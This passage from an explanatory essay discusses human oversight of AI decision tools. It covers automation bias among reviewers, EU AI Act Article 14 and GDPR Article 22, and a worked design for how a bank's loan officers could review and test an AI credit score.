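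**Outcome feedback.** Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out may not be enough to teach them when to distrust a tool. The doctors with the invented drug saw the result of every case and still believed in a meaningless label. Practice with a tool may not be enough either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The doctors got their feedback one case at a time, but a bank could give officers a summary, such as the repayment rate of applicants with irregular incomes whom they approved against the tool's advice. To learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of them and accept that some will default.

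**Limits on caseload.** *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

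Faas and colleagues ran design workshops, so they did not compare workloads or show how many cases are too many. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists made larger mistakes under time pressure, but no more reversals. The effect of a limit on staffing is easier to calculate. An officer with forty files in a four-hour afternoon has six minutes for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the officer can review only 16 files, so the bank needs two and a half times as many officers or has to review fewer files.

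**Monitoring by group.** Gaube and colleagues recommend that someone monitor the fairness of decisions across many cases over days or weeks, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot. Their paper does not measure the effect of doing this. A bank could use its override logs, but it would need many files. In the earlier example, an officer overrode the red light for 12% of men and 4% of women. With 50 files from each group, that eight-point gap could be chance. With 200 from each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 3 to 13 points.

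### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit scoring, hiring, education, medicine and public administration. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

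The article reproduced in the appendix to Langer and colleagues' paper requires a system to enable its reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Reviewers must also be able to stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

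Article 14 also says that reviewers must be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its history to explain why it names only this one.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

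Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Since the Schufa ruling, an organisation cannot avoid the rule simply by adding a person who draws strongly on an automated score.

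### Awareness and performance

Laux and Ruschemeier think the awareness duty falls mainly on the wrong party. The developer has to make awareness possible, but automation bias happens at the bank or hospital using the tool, where managers set the workload and incentives. The Act requires those organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 does not make the organisations responsible for awareness of the bias. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that bias caused a wrong decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is often unknown.

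A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still show it. A developer might argue that it had met the duty by displaying a general warning like the one Vicente and Matute tested. In their third experiment, people who read that warning followed the AI's wrong advice almost as often as people who did not.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether the reviewer has heard about overreliance and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but a bank could meet every item even if its officers caught no errors. The auditor could instead test whether reviewers detect errors and override them correctly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the law's requirements to verification methods, also includes an assessment of whether operators can supervise a system and intervene.

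The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, calls for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems must pass. It argues that if reviewers cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. This resembles Green's demand for evidence before adoption, but specifies the kind of evidence.

Langer and colleagues object to relying on tests alone for practical reasons. Good studies need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. An organisation might have to repeat the studies after each software update or change of staff, which small firms could not afford. Fairness is harder to test than accuracy because its definitions conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. For credit decisions,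 that seems too lenient, since a checklist can give a clear result and still miss the problem. Planted files would be a cheaper test than a full trial, and a lender could use them continuously.

### A design for the loan officer

Suppose a German bank receives 40 loan applications in an afternoon, and its tool marks eight red and 32 green. The loan officer has time to review 16 properly. The bank sends the officer the eight red files, seven randomly chosen green ones, and one planted file, all with the score hidden. If the officer received only red files, hiding the score would be pointless because the officer would know the tool had marked them all red.

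The bank approves the other 25 automatically and says so, instead of putting an officer's name on files nobody read. The rule on solely automated decisions may then apply to these approvals, so the bank needs to rely on one of the rule's exceptions and offer customers a human review.

One of the red files is from the couple with the severance agreement. The application form now has a free-text field, so the agreement is in the file. A colleague has removed their names, sex and nationality. The officer first answers two questions: what would a refusal mean for these applicants, and what does the form leave out? The couple spend €2,400 a month, the loan would cost €400 a month, and the severance pay is €40,000 after tax (all figures are invented). They would spend €28,000 over the ten months before the pension starts, leaving €12,000. The officer provisionally approves the loan.

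The red light then appears, along with its main reason ("no current income") and a notice that the score does not count severance pay. The officer keeps the first decision and cites the agreement. Accepting the red light would also have required citing a fact from the file, so it would have been no less work than overriding it.

| Part of the design | Problem it mainly addresses | Support for it |
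|---|---|---|
| Deciding before the score appears | Deference | An experiment with online volunteers, which combined it with two other designs |
| A notice of what the score leaves out | Deference | Mixed results for more general warnings |
| A fact from the file for either answer | Deference | Indirect, from Skitka's experiment on accountability |
| Questions about the applicants' situation | Fading | An argument by Jovchevski and colleagues |
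| Hiding names, sex and nationality | Biased overriding | Indirect, from Jobindex's recruiters |
| Comparing overrides by group | Biased overriding | A proposal by Gaube and colleagues |

Hiding identities matters more here than in an ordinary review because the officer commits to an answer before seeing the score, which could correct a prejudice. Someone outside the lending team would have to keep the data on sex and nationality so that the bank could still compare overrides by group. The design does little about an officer who is short of approvals this month and avoids asking an awkward question, a problem that calls for different targets. An employee could also enter a false income undetected unless someone checked the documents.

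The bank should try the design on half of its officers, chosen at random, before relying on it. If officers now catch 30% of planted errors and the bank hopes for 50%, it needs about 93 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten officers in each half, each reviewing one file with a planted error every afternoon, would review enough in two working weeks, though the test would need to run somewhat longer if officers differ a lot. The bank should also plant some files with correct recommendations, because officers who become suspicious of everything will catch more of the tool's errors but also overturn fair decisions.
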